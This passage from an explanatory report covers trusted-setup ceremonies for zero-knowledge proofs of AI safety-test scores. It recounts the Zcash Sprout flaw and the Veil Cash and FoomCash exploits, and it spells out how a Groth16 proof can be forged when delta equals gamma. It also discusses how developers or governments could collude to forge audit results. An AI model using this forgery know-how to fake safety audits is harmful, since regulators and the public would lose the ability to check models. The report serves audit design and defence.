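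That month the company also warned two other cryptocurrencies, Horizen and Komodo, without telling them what the flaw was. It estimated that this would cover more than two thirds of the affected capital, and thought that telling more projects would add risk for little gain. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 5 February 2019, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues posted a corrected version of their paper the same day.

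The secrecy probably protected Zcash's users. But for more than eight months, nobody could verify the Sprout ceremony without an earlier copy of the transcript, and the company gave a false reason for the transcript's absence. An auditor should treat a missing transcript as a failed check, even if the explanation sounds innocent.

### A total to check against

Electric Coin Company believes that nobody used the flaw. It argues that few people had the skill to find it and few had downloaded the transcript. The company also searched the blockchain for traces of an attack and found none, and it had a running total to monitor.

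Payments inside Zcash's hidden pool are secret, but the amounts entering and leaving it are public. If users have put in 1,000 coins and taken out 400, the pool should hold 600. A counterfeiter could create 5,000 more inside it, but further withdrawals totaling more than 600 would show everyone that something was wrong. A network that refuses withdrawals beyond that total limits the damage to 600 coins. Honest users with coins still in the pool would bear the loss, and everyone else's money would keep its value.

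A positive total doesn't prove that nobody counterfeited. Someone could have taken out 500 counterfeit coins while the honest owners left theirs in the pool, and the total would still be 100. So the company says only that it has detected no counterfeiting.

An AI audit has no such total. If a developer forges a score of 99% on a safety test, the forgery doesn't change any total that others can check, so ten forged scores are no easier to notice than one.

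### Veil Cash and FoomCash

zkSecurity calls the attacks of February 2026 the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Veil Cash let people deposit 0.1 ETH at a time (ETH is Ethereum's currency) and withdraw it anonymously with a proof that they had made a deposit. FoomCash was a lottery that used similar proofs for its payouts. Both used Groth16 and made their keys with snarkjs.

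When snarkjs creates a key file for a new circuit, it sets [δ] to the generator, the same value as [γ], as a placeholder until the first phase 2 contribution changes it. Neither project made a contribution, so both deployed a key with [δ] equal to [γ]. In the Groth16 equation, the factors e(P, [γ]) and e(C, [δ]) then merge into e(P + C, [γ]). An attacker can set C = −P to make this factor 1, then copy A and B from the verification key to satisfy the remaining equation, e(A, B) = e([α], [β]). The public statement no longer affects the result, so the verifier accepts any statement.

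Equal values are fatal even if nobody knows the number behind them, because the forger only needs them to cancel.

### Why nobody noticed

Ordinary tests can't detect a skipped phase 2. A key with δ = 1 is well formed, so the verifier accepts honest proofs. The verifier also rejects an honest proof if the tester changes a public value. Only a test that sets C = −P would have revealed the problem.

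iden3's *snarkjs* manual says that the first key file is unsafe and needs at least one contribution before production use. But when zkSecurity skipped the contribution as an experiment, snarkjs still exported a verification key.

Rekt's *Default Settings*, an article on a site where anonymous writers cover cryptocurrency losses, reports that Pashov Audit Group had reviewed Veil Cash, but the review did not cover the verifier contract. zkSecurity admits that the same could have happened to one of its own clients, since reviewers often don't see what a client finally deploys. It says it will now insist on seeing the final deployment.

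After the attacks, the security company Dedaub searched many Ethereum-type blockchains for other verifiers with equal values. It found none with significant recent activity or money in them. A proposed change would make snarkjs check for equal values, but it is unclear whether iden3 has merged it, so users should do the check themselves.

### What the two projects lost

According to DefiLlama, an attacker took only 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,700, from Veil Cash in 29 withdrawals on 20–21 February. The attacker later returned it. Rekt adds that the security firm Decurity had meanwhile moved another 2.025 ETH from the project's other pools to safety. The two amounts total about 5 ETH, which probably explains why zkSecurity gives the loss as 5 ETH in its summary and as 2.9 ETH further down.

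FoomCash lost far more a few days later. Ten forged proofs on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, and 30 on Ethereum drained more than 99.9% of the funds in its two lottery contracts.

Estimates of the FoomCash loss differ. zkSecurity gives about $1.5 million in one place and $1.4 million in another. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base, while Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. The estimates probably differ because they price FoomCash's own token differently. Rekt counts about 24.3 trillion tokens, and zkSecurity's figures, converted to the same unit, add up to nearly the same number.

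Accounts also differ on who took the money. zkSecurity says that well-meaning hackers emptied both contracts before criminals could, and that websites that reported an attack were wrong. An early report on the exchange MEXC's site described only the larger transaction, about $1.83 million, as a rescue.

Rekt agrees with zkSecurity about Ethereum, where Decurity returned $1.84 million within hours and later received a $100,000 fee. On Base, the hacker duha_real took about $320,000 and kept it. FoomCash asked for 90% back but gave in, because it had publicly offered the money to anyone whose code could take it. By Rekt's account, FoomCash lost about $420,000 in total, including Decurity's fee.

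zkSecurity is not a neutral witness here, since duha_real is a member of its team. Rekt's author is anonymous, but the article lists the transactions, including Decurity's repayment, and anyone can look these up on the blockchain. On that evidence, the Ethereum part was a rescue and the Base part was a prize that the winner kept.

### How to check a finished setup

An auditor who receives a proof about a model should make these checks before looking at the score. The commands are from snarkjs, which supports Groth16 and PLONK.

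1. **List every layer of the proof and its SRS.** The auditor asks which proof system, curve and commitment scheme each layer uses, and which ceremony produced its SRS. The list has to include any wrapper around a transparent proof. The check fails if the developer can't name a ceremony, or if the SRS came from a test routine or the developer's own computer. One such layer is enough to make the whole proof unconvincing.

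2. **Compare the setup's output with the security proof.** The Sprout flaw would have passed all the other checks in this list. The auditor therefore needs to know that a published security proof exists for this exact scheme, and that it covers every point the ceremony made public, including points that appear only in the transcript. A scheme that borrows its proof from a similar one fails, as Sprout's did. Public records of known flaws are also worth a search. The American government's database, for example, lists Sprout's under NVD's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019).

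3. **Verify the transcript.** The command `snarkjs powersoftau verify` checks every contribution to phase 1 and prints a hash for each. If all is well, it reports "Powers Of tau file OK!" iden3 also offers ready-made files with 54 contributions, in every size from 2⁸ to 2²⁸ constraints, and publishes their hashes. A failure here is an error message, a file whose hash differs from the published one, or a transcript that nobody can produce.

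4. **Rebuild the verification key from the circuit and the SRS.** The auditor compiles the agreed circuit from its source code. For PLONK, anyone can then derive the complete key. For Groth16, nobody can recompute δ, so the auditor needs the final file from phase 2. The command `snarkjs zkey verify` checks all the contributions in that file and whether it belongs to the circuit, and the auditor then exports the key from it. If the file doesn't match, the developer may have changed the circuit after the agreement, for instance to make the scoring rule more lenient. A different version of the compiler can also cause a mismatch, so the developer should supply the exact build instructions. Circuitscan's *Circom Build Zip* is an example of such a package, with the source code and everything needed to recompile a circuit and compare the result.

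5. **Look for default and equal values.** In a Groth16 key from snarkjs, these are in the fields `vk_gamma_2` and `vk_delta_2`. On the curve BN254, the placeholder begins with the digits 1085704699. It is normal for γ to have this value. If δ has it too, nobody contributed to phase 2. If [α] and [β] are also generators, nobody contributed to phase 1 either, and in a KZG setup the same is true if [τ] equals G. The auditor should also submit a forged proof with A = [α], B = [β] and C = −P, which a sound verifier rejects.

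6. **Find a contribution from someone trustworthy.** Different values of γ and δ show only that somebody contributed to phase 2, and that may have been the developer alone. The auditor should ask a contributor they trust for the hash of their contribution, and look for it in the output of steps 3 and 4. For Groth16, they need such a person in each phase. The names in the file are no evidence, since iden3 notes that a contributor can enter anything as a name. If the hash is missing, the project may have copied the SRS before that person took part, or someone may have dropped the contribution.

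7. **Compare the deployed key with the rebuilt one.** The key that matters is the one inside the program or contract that actually checks the proofs. Programs write the same point in different formats, so the auditor may have to convert the keys first. If they still differ, the earlier steps examined a setup that isn't in use. An auditor who checks a proof on their own computer can avoid this problem by using the key from step 4.

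Step 6 requires the whole chain of contributions because no one can tell from the final string who took part. Only the correctness proofs show that the last participant didn't replace everyone else's work with their own string.

A check can fail because the developer made an honest mistake, such as forgetting a command, as the developers of Veil Cash and FoomCash seem to have done. Even then, the auditor can't accept the proof on a promise that nobody exploited the mistake. The developer has to repair the setup and make a new proof under the new key.

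### No check can show that a secret is gone

If two participants draw the same number s and receive the same string, they publish the same points and the same valid correctness proof, even if one erases s at once and the other first copies it to a memory stick. No examination of the transcript can show which one kept a copy.

Witnesses can't confirm that a participant destroyed every copy of the secret number. They can watch the participant burn a computer, but they can't see whether a program sent the number elsewhere an hour earlier. A participant who deliberately kept a copy could also burn a computer in front of them.

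Wang and colleagues mention a theoretical exception, in which quantum computation allows a proof of deletion under special conditions. Roughly, this works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Today's ceremonies use ordinary numbers, which anyone can copy, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

Honest participants can also believe they have erased their secrets when they haven't. NCC Group points out that when a function finishes, its variables stay in memory until something overwrites them. A programmer can add a command that overwrites the secret with zeros, but the compiler may remove the command because the program never uses that memory again. Some programming languages have tools to prevent this, such as the `zeroize` package for Rust. Reviewers of ceremony software should check that it uses such a tool.

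An auditor who contributed to the ceremony has the best evidence of erasure, because they know what they did with their own secret, while everyone else has to trust someone's claim that a secret was erased.

### Can a secure enclave help?

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in it. In a setup, the program in the enclave would choose the secret at random, compute the points from it and then erase it. The attestation would then provide evidence that no transcript can, that the contribution came from a program that erases its secret.

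This evidence is reliable only if the hardware is secure. Wang and colleagues say that this approach relies on significant assumptions about the enclave's security, which have turned out to be false in real products. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory during the computation gets the secret. An attacker who has extracted the processor's signing key, or a manufacturer that kept a copy of it, can generate the secret on a normal computer and sign a false attestation.

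If researchers break an enclave years after the setup, they can't recover a number that it really erased. But the auditor would have to consider whether someone else already knew about the weakness during the setup.

Parties who distrust each other would therefore be unwise to let a single enclave generate a whole SRS. But using an enclave for one contribution among several can only help, because the setup stays secure if any other participant erased their share. Enclaves are most useful to participants who rent a server for a large phase 1 file, because they make it harder for the hosting company to read the secret. Organisers can also ask for enclaves from different manufacturers, so that one hardware flaw doesn't expose all of them. They still need several independently written programs, because an attestation for a faulty program is just as valid as one for a correct program.

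## Who could run a setup for audits shared by rival developers or states

Rivals can make an SRS they all accept without an organiser they all trust. Each rival contributes to the same ceremony, erases its own secret number and checks that its contribution is in the transcript. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) notes that one honest participant is enough to keep a ceremony secure, so a rival that follows these steps is safe even if all the others collude.

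The argument holds only if the rival's number was secret and later proofs use the SRS made with it. It also gives no assurance to people who can't contribute. These conditions are harder to meet between states than they were for Zcash or Ethereum.

### Machines that a rival built

A participant may have to use a computer that a rival designed or tampered with. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers how hostile states could check each other's use of AI chips. It treats every processor as untrustworthy unless the state that relies on it made it at home. Inspection is not enough, because researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only a chip's chemical doping, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

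An air gap doesn't help if a rigged machine generates a number that its maker can predict. The participant could throw dice instead (99 throws provide enough randomness for a 255-bit number), but a rigged program could ignore the results.

A participant's best protection is to contribute several times, using machines from different makers and independently written programs. Each machine generates its own number and takes its own turn, so a rival would have to rig all of them. The participant shouldn't run the same number through two machines to compare the results, because either machine could leak it.

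This also works for countries that make no chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two hostile blocs each build a security processor for the same device, which locks if the processors' outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as the blocs don't collude. In a ceremony, such a country could contribute twice, once from a computer made in each bloc. The blocs would have to share what they had stolen to learn both secret numbers.

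A rigged computer could also falsely report that the transcript is valid. But the check uses only public data, so the participant can repeat it on as many machines as they like, even years later.

### Contributors who all want weak audits

Rival developers may still share an interest in audits that everybody passes. If they are the only contributors to the setup, they can all keep their secret numbers and forge good scores for each other. Adding more developers with the same interest would not make the setup safer for the public.

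The group therefore needs a contributor who would suffer from weak audits, such as a regulator or a consumer organisation. One such contributor is enough if the number they contribute stays secret.

Developers would also take a risk by colluding. If they pool their numbers, each of them learns τ and can forge proofs against the others. Any employee who sees τ can expose the scheme by publishing τ anonymously, since anyone can multiply G by it and compare the result with [τ]. The colluders could use a protocol that computes forged proofs without showing τ to anyone, but then they would all have to cooperate on every forgery.

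Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Subverting a ceremony with many contributors requires many accomplices, but they may be loyal. A single contributor who wants strict audits is better protection than a large number of contributors.

### Governments that can give orders

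A government can order its developers to keep their numbers, hand them over and tell nobody. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies act as one. Under that assumption, other states should count all contributions from that country as a single contribution.

A government order can't recover a developer's number once the developer has erased it, which is a reason to hold the ceremony early, before governments care much about the proofs. But outsiders can't rule out an earlier secret order, so the ceremony needs at least one contributor beyond that government's reach. A foreign government can contribute itself, while the country's own citizens have to find another contributor their government can't reach.

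### Members who join later

A state that joins an agreement after two years has not contributed a number to the SRS. It can add one and then rely on proofs made under the new SRS, but not on earlier proofs, because the original members could have colluded to forge them. Developers also have to make new KZG commitments. If they already published a hash of the weights, they can prove under the new SRS that the new commitment contains the same weights.

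When a new member joins a group that uses Groth16, the newcomer has to contribute to phase 1, so phase 2 starts again for every circuit. Older members who want to rely on having erased their own secrets must then contribute to phase 2 again. If an eighth member joined a group that used ten circuits, and all eight contributed for each circuit, phase 2 would need 80 new contributions.

With a universal setup, the newcomer makes one contribution, and developers and auditors derive new keys from the result. The increase in proof size and verification time can be small. For the circuit in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), switching from Groth16 to PLONK would increase the proof from 256 to about 500 bytes and verification time from 8.2 to about 25 milliseconds. A group that expects to grow should therefore choose a universal setup, and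 could admit new members once a year to limit how often everyone changes keys.

### The curve and the code

Rivals may suspect each other of promoting a curve with a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie point out that DES, an older American encryption standard, was suspected of this kind of weakness, as Dual EC was. A hidden weakness in the curve would defeat the self-participation argument, because someone who could compute τ from [τ] wouldn't need any participant's number.

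Aarne and Petrie recommend that states that distrust each other design sensitive components together and justify every choice, because a designer would struggle to explain a choice that served only a hidden purpose. To choose a curve, the parties could agree on the criteria and then each run the search for a curve that meets them.

If the parties still disagree, they can hold two ceremonies, each on a different curve, and require two proofs of every statement. A verifier accepts the statement only if both proofs pass, so a weakness in one curve isn't enough to get a false statement accepted. Both proofs must refer to the same hash of the weights, or a developer could use a different model for each. Proving takes roughly twice as long.

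Contributors can each write their own software, as long as they share a file format and a set of checks. They need to agree more closely on the circuit, because a mistake there affects everyone's results. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that rival states develop verification tools either in public or jointly, as American and Soviet teams did during the Cold War. It also suggests large prizes for anyone who finds a flaw, because outsiders may notice something that even the great powers have missed.

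The organizers of a ceremony could offer a prize to anyone who presented a contributor's secret number, which everybody could check against the published point [s]. An unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that no number had been stolen, since a state that had stolen one would be unlikely to give it up for money.

### A loser who says the setup was rigged

Suppose a proof shows that a developer in one state passed a safety test, and a rival state says the proof is forged. If the rival contributed to the setup, its accusation can be true only if its own secret number leaked too. It may well claim this happened, perhaps because spies broke into its computer, and nobody can prove otherwise.

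The parties can settle the matter without finding out who is right. The accusing state adds a new contribution to the SRS, and the developer proves the same score again for the model whose hash it published earlier. If the new proof passes, the old setup no longer matters. A transparent proof would also work. Either proof requires the original weights and test data, so the agreement should require the developer to keep them.

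The agreement should also limit how often a party can demand a new proof and say who pays for it. Otherwise, a state could harass its rival's developers with repeated demands. If a developer refused to provide a new proof, that would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove forgery.

Someone still has to judge the dispute. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission where the parties can clear up ambiguous findings. If that fails, they propose more focused investigations, then more intrusive ones, and in extreme cases a temporary shutdown of the suspect's AI computers. Cankaya warns that verification deters nobody if cheaters can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating.

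A new proof helps outsiders only if they trust someone who contributed to the new setup. Otherwise, they may think both sides staged the dispute.

### Two states, four developers and a civil-society body

Suppose states X and Y agree that their developers must prove the scores of new models on certain safety tests. X has the developers X1 and X2, and Y has Y1 and Y2. Neither state funds or directs Z, a civil-society body. All seven contribute to one universal setup with 2²⁸ powers. Each handles a file of about 17 GB, and even if each takes a day, they finish in a week.

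Forging a proof requires all seven numbers. The table shows whose erasure of their own number would be enough to protect each party, and who could forge a proof if those contributors had not taken part. These results hold if each government can make its own developers cooperate.

| Who must believe the proof | Any one of these contributors would suffice | Who could forge without them |
|---|---|---|
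| Government X | X, or X1 or X2 under its supervision | Y, Y1, Y2 and Z together |
| Government Y | Y, or Y1 or Y2 under its supervision | X, X1, X2 and Z together |
| A developer, such as X1 | X1 | both governments, the other three developers and Z together |
| Z | Z | both governments and all four developers together |
| The public in X, for a proof about Y1 | X, X1, X2 or Z | Y, Y1 and Y2 together |
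| The public in X, for a proof about X1 | Y, Y1, Y2 or Z | X, X1 and X2 together |
| A third country that didn't contribute | Z, or any of the other six if X and Y don't collude | both governments and all four developers together |

The public in Y is in the mirror image of the position of the public in X.

A rival government's participation can therefore protect citizens from deception by their own government. If X wanted to deceive its public about the safety of X1's model, it would need Y's number, and Y has little reason to help. The two governments might cooperate if they had the same thing to hide, for instance that both had quietly allowed their developers to ignore the safety tests. Only Z's contribution would then prevent the deception.

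The contributions of X, Y and Z would be enough for both governments, Z and the public to trust the setup. The four developers' contributions add little protection for anyone else, because their governments can make them cooperate. The developers contribute so that they can believe proofs about their competitors without trusting any government.

People who doubt Z can ask for more bodies like it, preferably in different countries. If the governments refused to admit Z, Z could still download the finished string and add its own number, but this would protect people only if the developers then used Z's version for their proofs. So whoever decides which SRS the developers use has real power, even without knowing any secrets.

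### Who could convene the ceremony

The convener organises the ceremony and announces the official SRS, while the contributors supply the secret randomness. If an organisation does both, its contribution is treated the same as any other.

A bad convener could turn people away, lose files, or announce an SRS that leaves out a contributor's number. Contributors would notice most of this if each kept a copy of the files and signed a hash of the final SRS. The agreement must also bar the convener from turning away anyone who has to rely on the proofs. With these safeguards, the convener mainly has to be competent and acceptable to all sides.

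*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sets a different rule in its framework for zero-knowledge audits of AI systems. The authority behind a KZG or Groth16 setup is trusted only if the public could observe the ceremony, and the audit's files include a reference to the ceremony. An auditor can use the reference to trace the SRS, but even a public ceremony doesn't protect anyone besides the developer if only the developer's friends contribute.

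The table gives a rough judgement of six types of convener. "Access" means the ability to bring all the rivals into the ceremony. The convener of a universal setup doesn't need access to anyone's model.

| Convener | Independence | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forum | low, as members may all want lenient audits | high | good among members, but outsiders depend on an invitation |
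| Government AI security institutes | low in the eyes of other states | high in AI testing, less certain in cryptography | good at home, and abroad if two institutes work together |
| Standards bodies | moderate | high in writing specifications | moderate, and probably slow |
| Private auditors | low if developers pay them | varies | limited |
| Universities | fairly high, but subject to their own government | high in cryptography | limited without official support |
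| International agency | highest if rival states share control | it would have to hire experts | potentially the best, but slow to establish |

Private auditors would find it hard to convene a large ceremony alone. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. Auditors can still contribute to a ceremony, and they should if they have to rely on the proofs. Having a standards body run the setup would not guarantee a sound design, since Dual EC, a flawed random number generator, became an international standard.

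*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that states acting together can set up shared certification authorities, which no single country can do. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to agree on trustworthy AI hardware, and expect it to begin with a quick interim standard based on existing technology. An agency that already did such work could easily run a setup ceremony, but the ceremony alone is hardly reason enough to create one.

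A joint committee of X's and Y's AI security institutes is probably the most practical convener, with universities in several countries storing the files. Neither institute has to trust the other, because both governments contribute to the setup. Z and the developers need a written right to take part, since the committee might otherwise leave them out.

### Does anyone require such proofs?

Ansari's overview of compute rules lists three that concern the training of large models. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in force. The American reporting rule for models above 10²⁶ operations no longer applies, because the government revoked the order behind it. The UK is still developing its approach, which has no statutory basis. None of the three imposes a duty on developers at inference, so none requires them to prove that a particular model gave a particular answer.

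Some developers want such evidence for their own reasons. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. The signatures would help the company detect tampering by insiders. They don't have to be SNARKs, and a design based on secure hardware wouldn't need an SRS.

### What the proposals for AI treaties say

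Researchers have proposed several detailed ways to check agreements that states might one day make about AI. These proposals rely mainly on hardware and people, and make almost no use of trusted setups.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They set SNARKs aside for two reasons unrelated to the setup: SNARKs reveal the model's architecture, and proving an answer takes about 500,000 times as much computation as producing it.

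The estimate of a 500,000-fold slowdown is probably far too high. Baker and colleagues treated zkLLM's 803-second proof for a 13-billion-parameter model as covering one token, and compared it with ordinary software that generates 668 tokens a second on the same type of chip. But Cankaya describes the same proof as covering 2,048 tokens, which works out to 0.39 seconds per token, or about 260 times as long as ordinary generation takes. *AViD Workshop 2026* also reports rapid progress, and calls real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years. On the other objection, Cankaya cites a proof system that hides everything about the architecture except its approximate size, but it works only for convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

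Harack and colleagues propose installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building another data centre, verified by both sides, where programs can examine secret data without revealing it. Their survey of cryptography covers encryption, digital signatures and hash-based commitments, none of which needs a trusted setup. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose checking test scores inside secure enclaves. They warn that the enclaves in existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

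Cankaya comes closest to addressing setups. In the paper's main plan, devices in the data centre record hashes of all network traffic, and the other side later picks some records at random. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, then repeat the recorded computations in a sealed room. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative "plan B" that would replace the sealed room if the proofs become practical. The paper mentions trusted setups in passing, noting that STARKs and another family of proofs avoid them and resist quantum computers but are larger.

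Plan B would depend heavily on the setup if it used KZG or Groth16. If a fraction p of the records is false, Cankaya calculates that n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of a developer's records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching the developer. But a developer who knows the setup secret can forge a proof for every false record, and then the chance is zero however many records the other side checks.

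Even with a perfect setup, a proof covers only the computation that a developer declares. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres and undeclared computations as a separate task. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms for governing inference as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### The example of nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem, because they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead while its owner wants to hide the design. Cankaya describes two American systems for this. CIVET analyses radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. TRIS does a similar job with custom-built hardware.

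Both sides must trust the same machine, which is difficult because the owner fears that it will reveal the design and the inspectors fear that it will pass a fake. According to Cankaya, researchers have worked on such equipment for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

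A ceremony avoids this difficulty because each rival uses its own machine and needs only one number to stay secret. In Cankaya's sealed room, by contrast, a single leaking computer could reveal a developer's weights.

The nuclear example is more useful as a guide to preparation. Harack and colleagues explain that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles depended on equipment that let American inspectors check the missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Engineers began developing this equipment years before the two countries signed. States that may want proofs about AI models could likewise agree on circuits, file formats and verification programs before they negotiate a treaty.

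But inspectors can return to a missile factory and measure the next missile, while nobody can inspect a number that its owner claims to have erased. And the missile example shows only that rivals can agree on equipment for checking physical objects, not that they would accept a mathematical argument that few of their officials can follow.

### Reasons to avoid a setup, and reasons to hold one

The easiest way to settle who should run a setup is to use transparent proofs, which don't need one. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of digital payment systems, says that a system without a trusted setup is preferable to an otherwise equivalent system with one. For X and Y, transparent proofs would remove the disputes about contributors, late members and leaked numbers. They would also protect against a state with a secret quantum computer, which could forge proofs in a system that uses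 KZG or Groth16 even if its rival had erased its own secret number.

If only a few parties need to believe the proofs, each can instead make its own SRS and keep the secret from the developers. Y1 would then need to make six proofs, for both governments, the other three developers and Z. For a model like TinyLlama, this would take about two hours instead of 21 minutes, based on the 1,256 seconds that Lim and Yong measured for a complete proof. That is tolerable for an occasional audit. But as with any setup made by a single auditor, the proofs wouldn't convince the public.

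A shared setup makes more sense when many people must be able to check the same proofs. It also lets developers use existing software, much of which is built on KZG. Replacing KZG with a transparent scheme takes work and may introduce new bugs, so a week-long ceremony may be easier.

Small proofs could also matter if states wanted to check each other continuously. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of computations a day. A million transparent proofs of one megabyte each would take up a terabyte, while a million Groth16 proofs would take up 192 megabytes. Proving is far too slow for this today, so saving storage does not yet justify a ceremony, though it could if proving becomes fast enough.

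Secrecy may be a better reason for small proofs. A rival that supplied part of the proving software could make it hide pieces of the weights in a proof's random masking, and a one-megabyte proof has much more room for this than a 192-byte one. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter when they come from computers that handle the weights. Developers should therefore generate the masking with their own software on their own machines, whichever proof system they choose.
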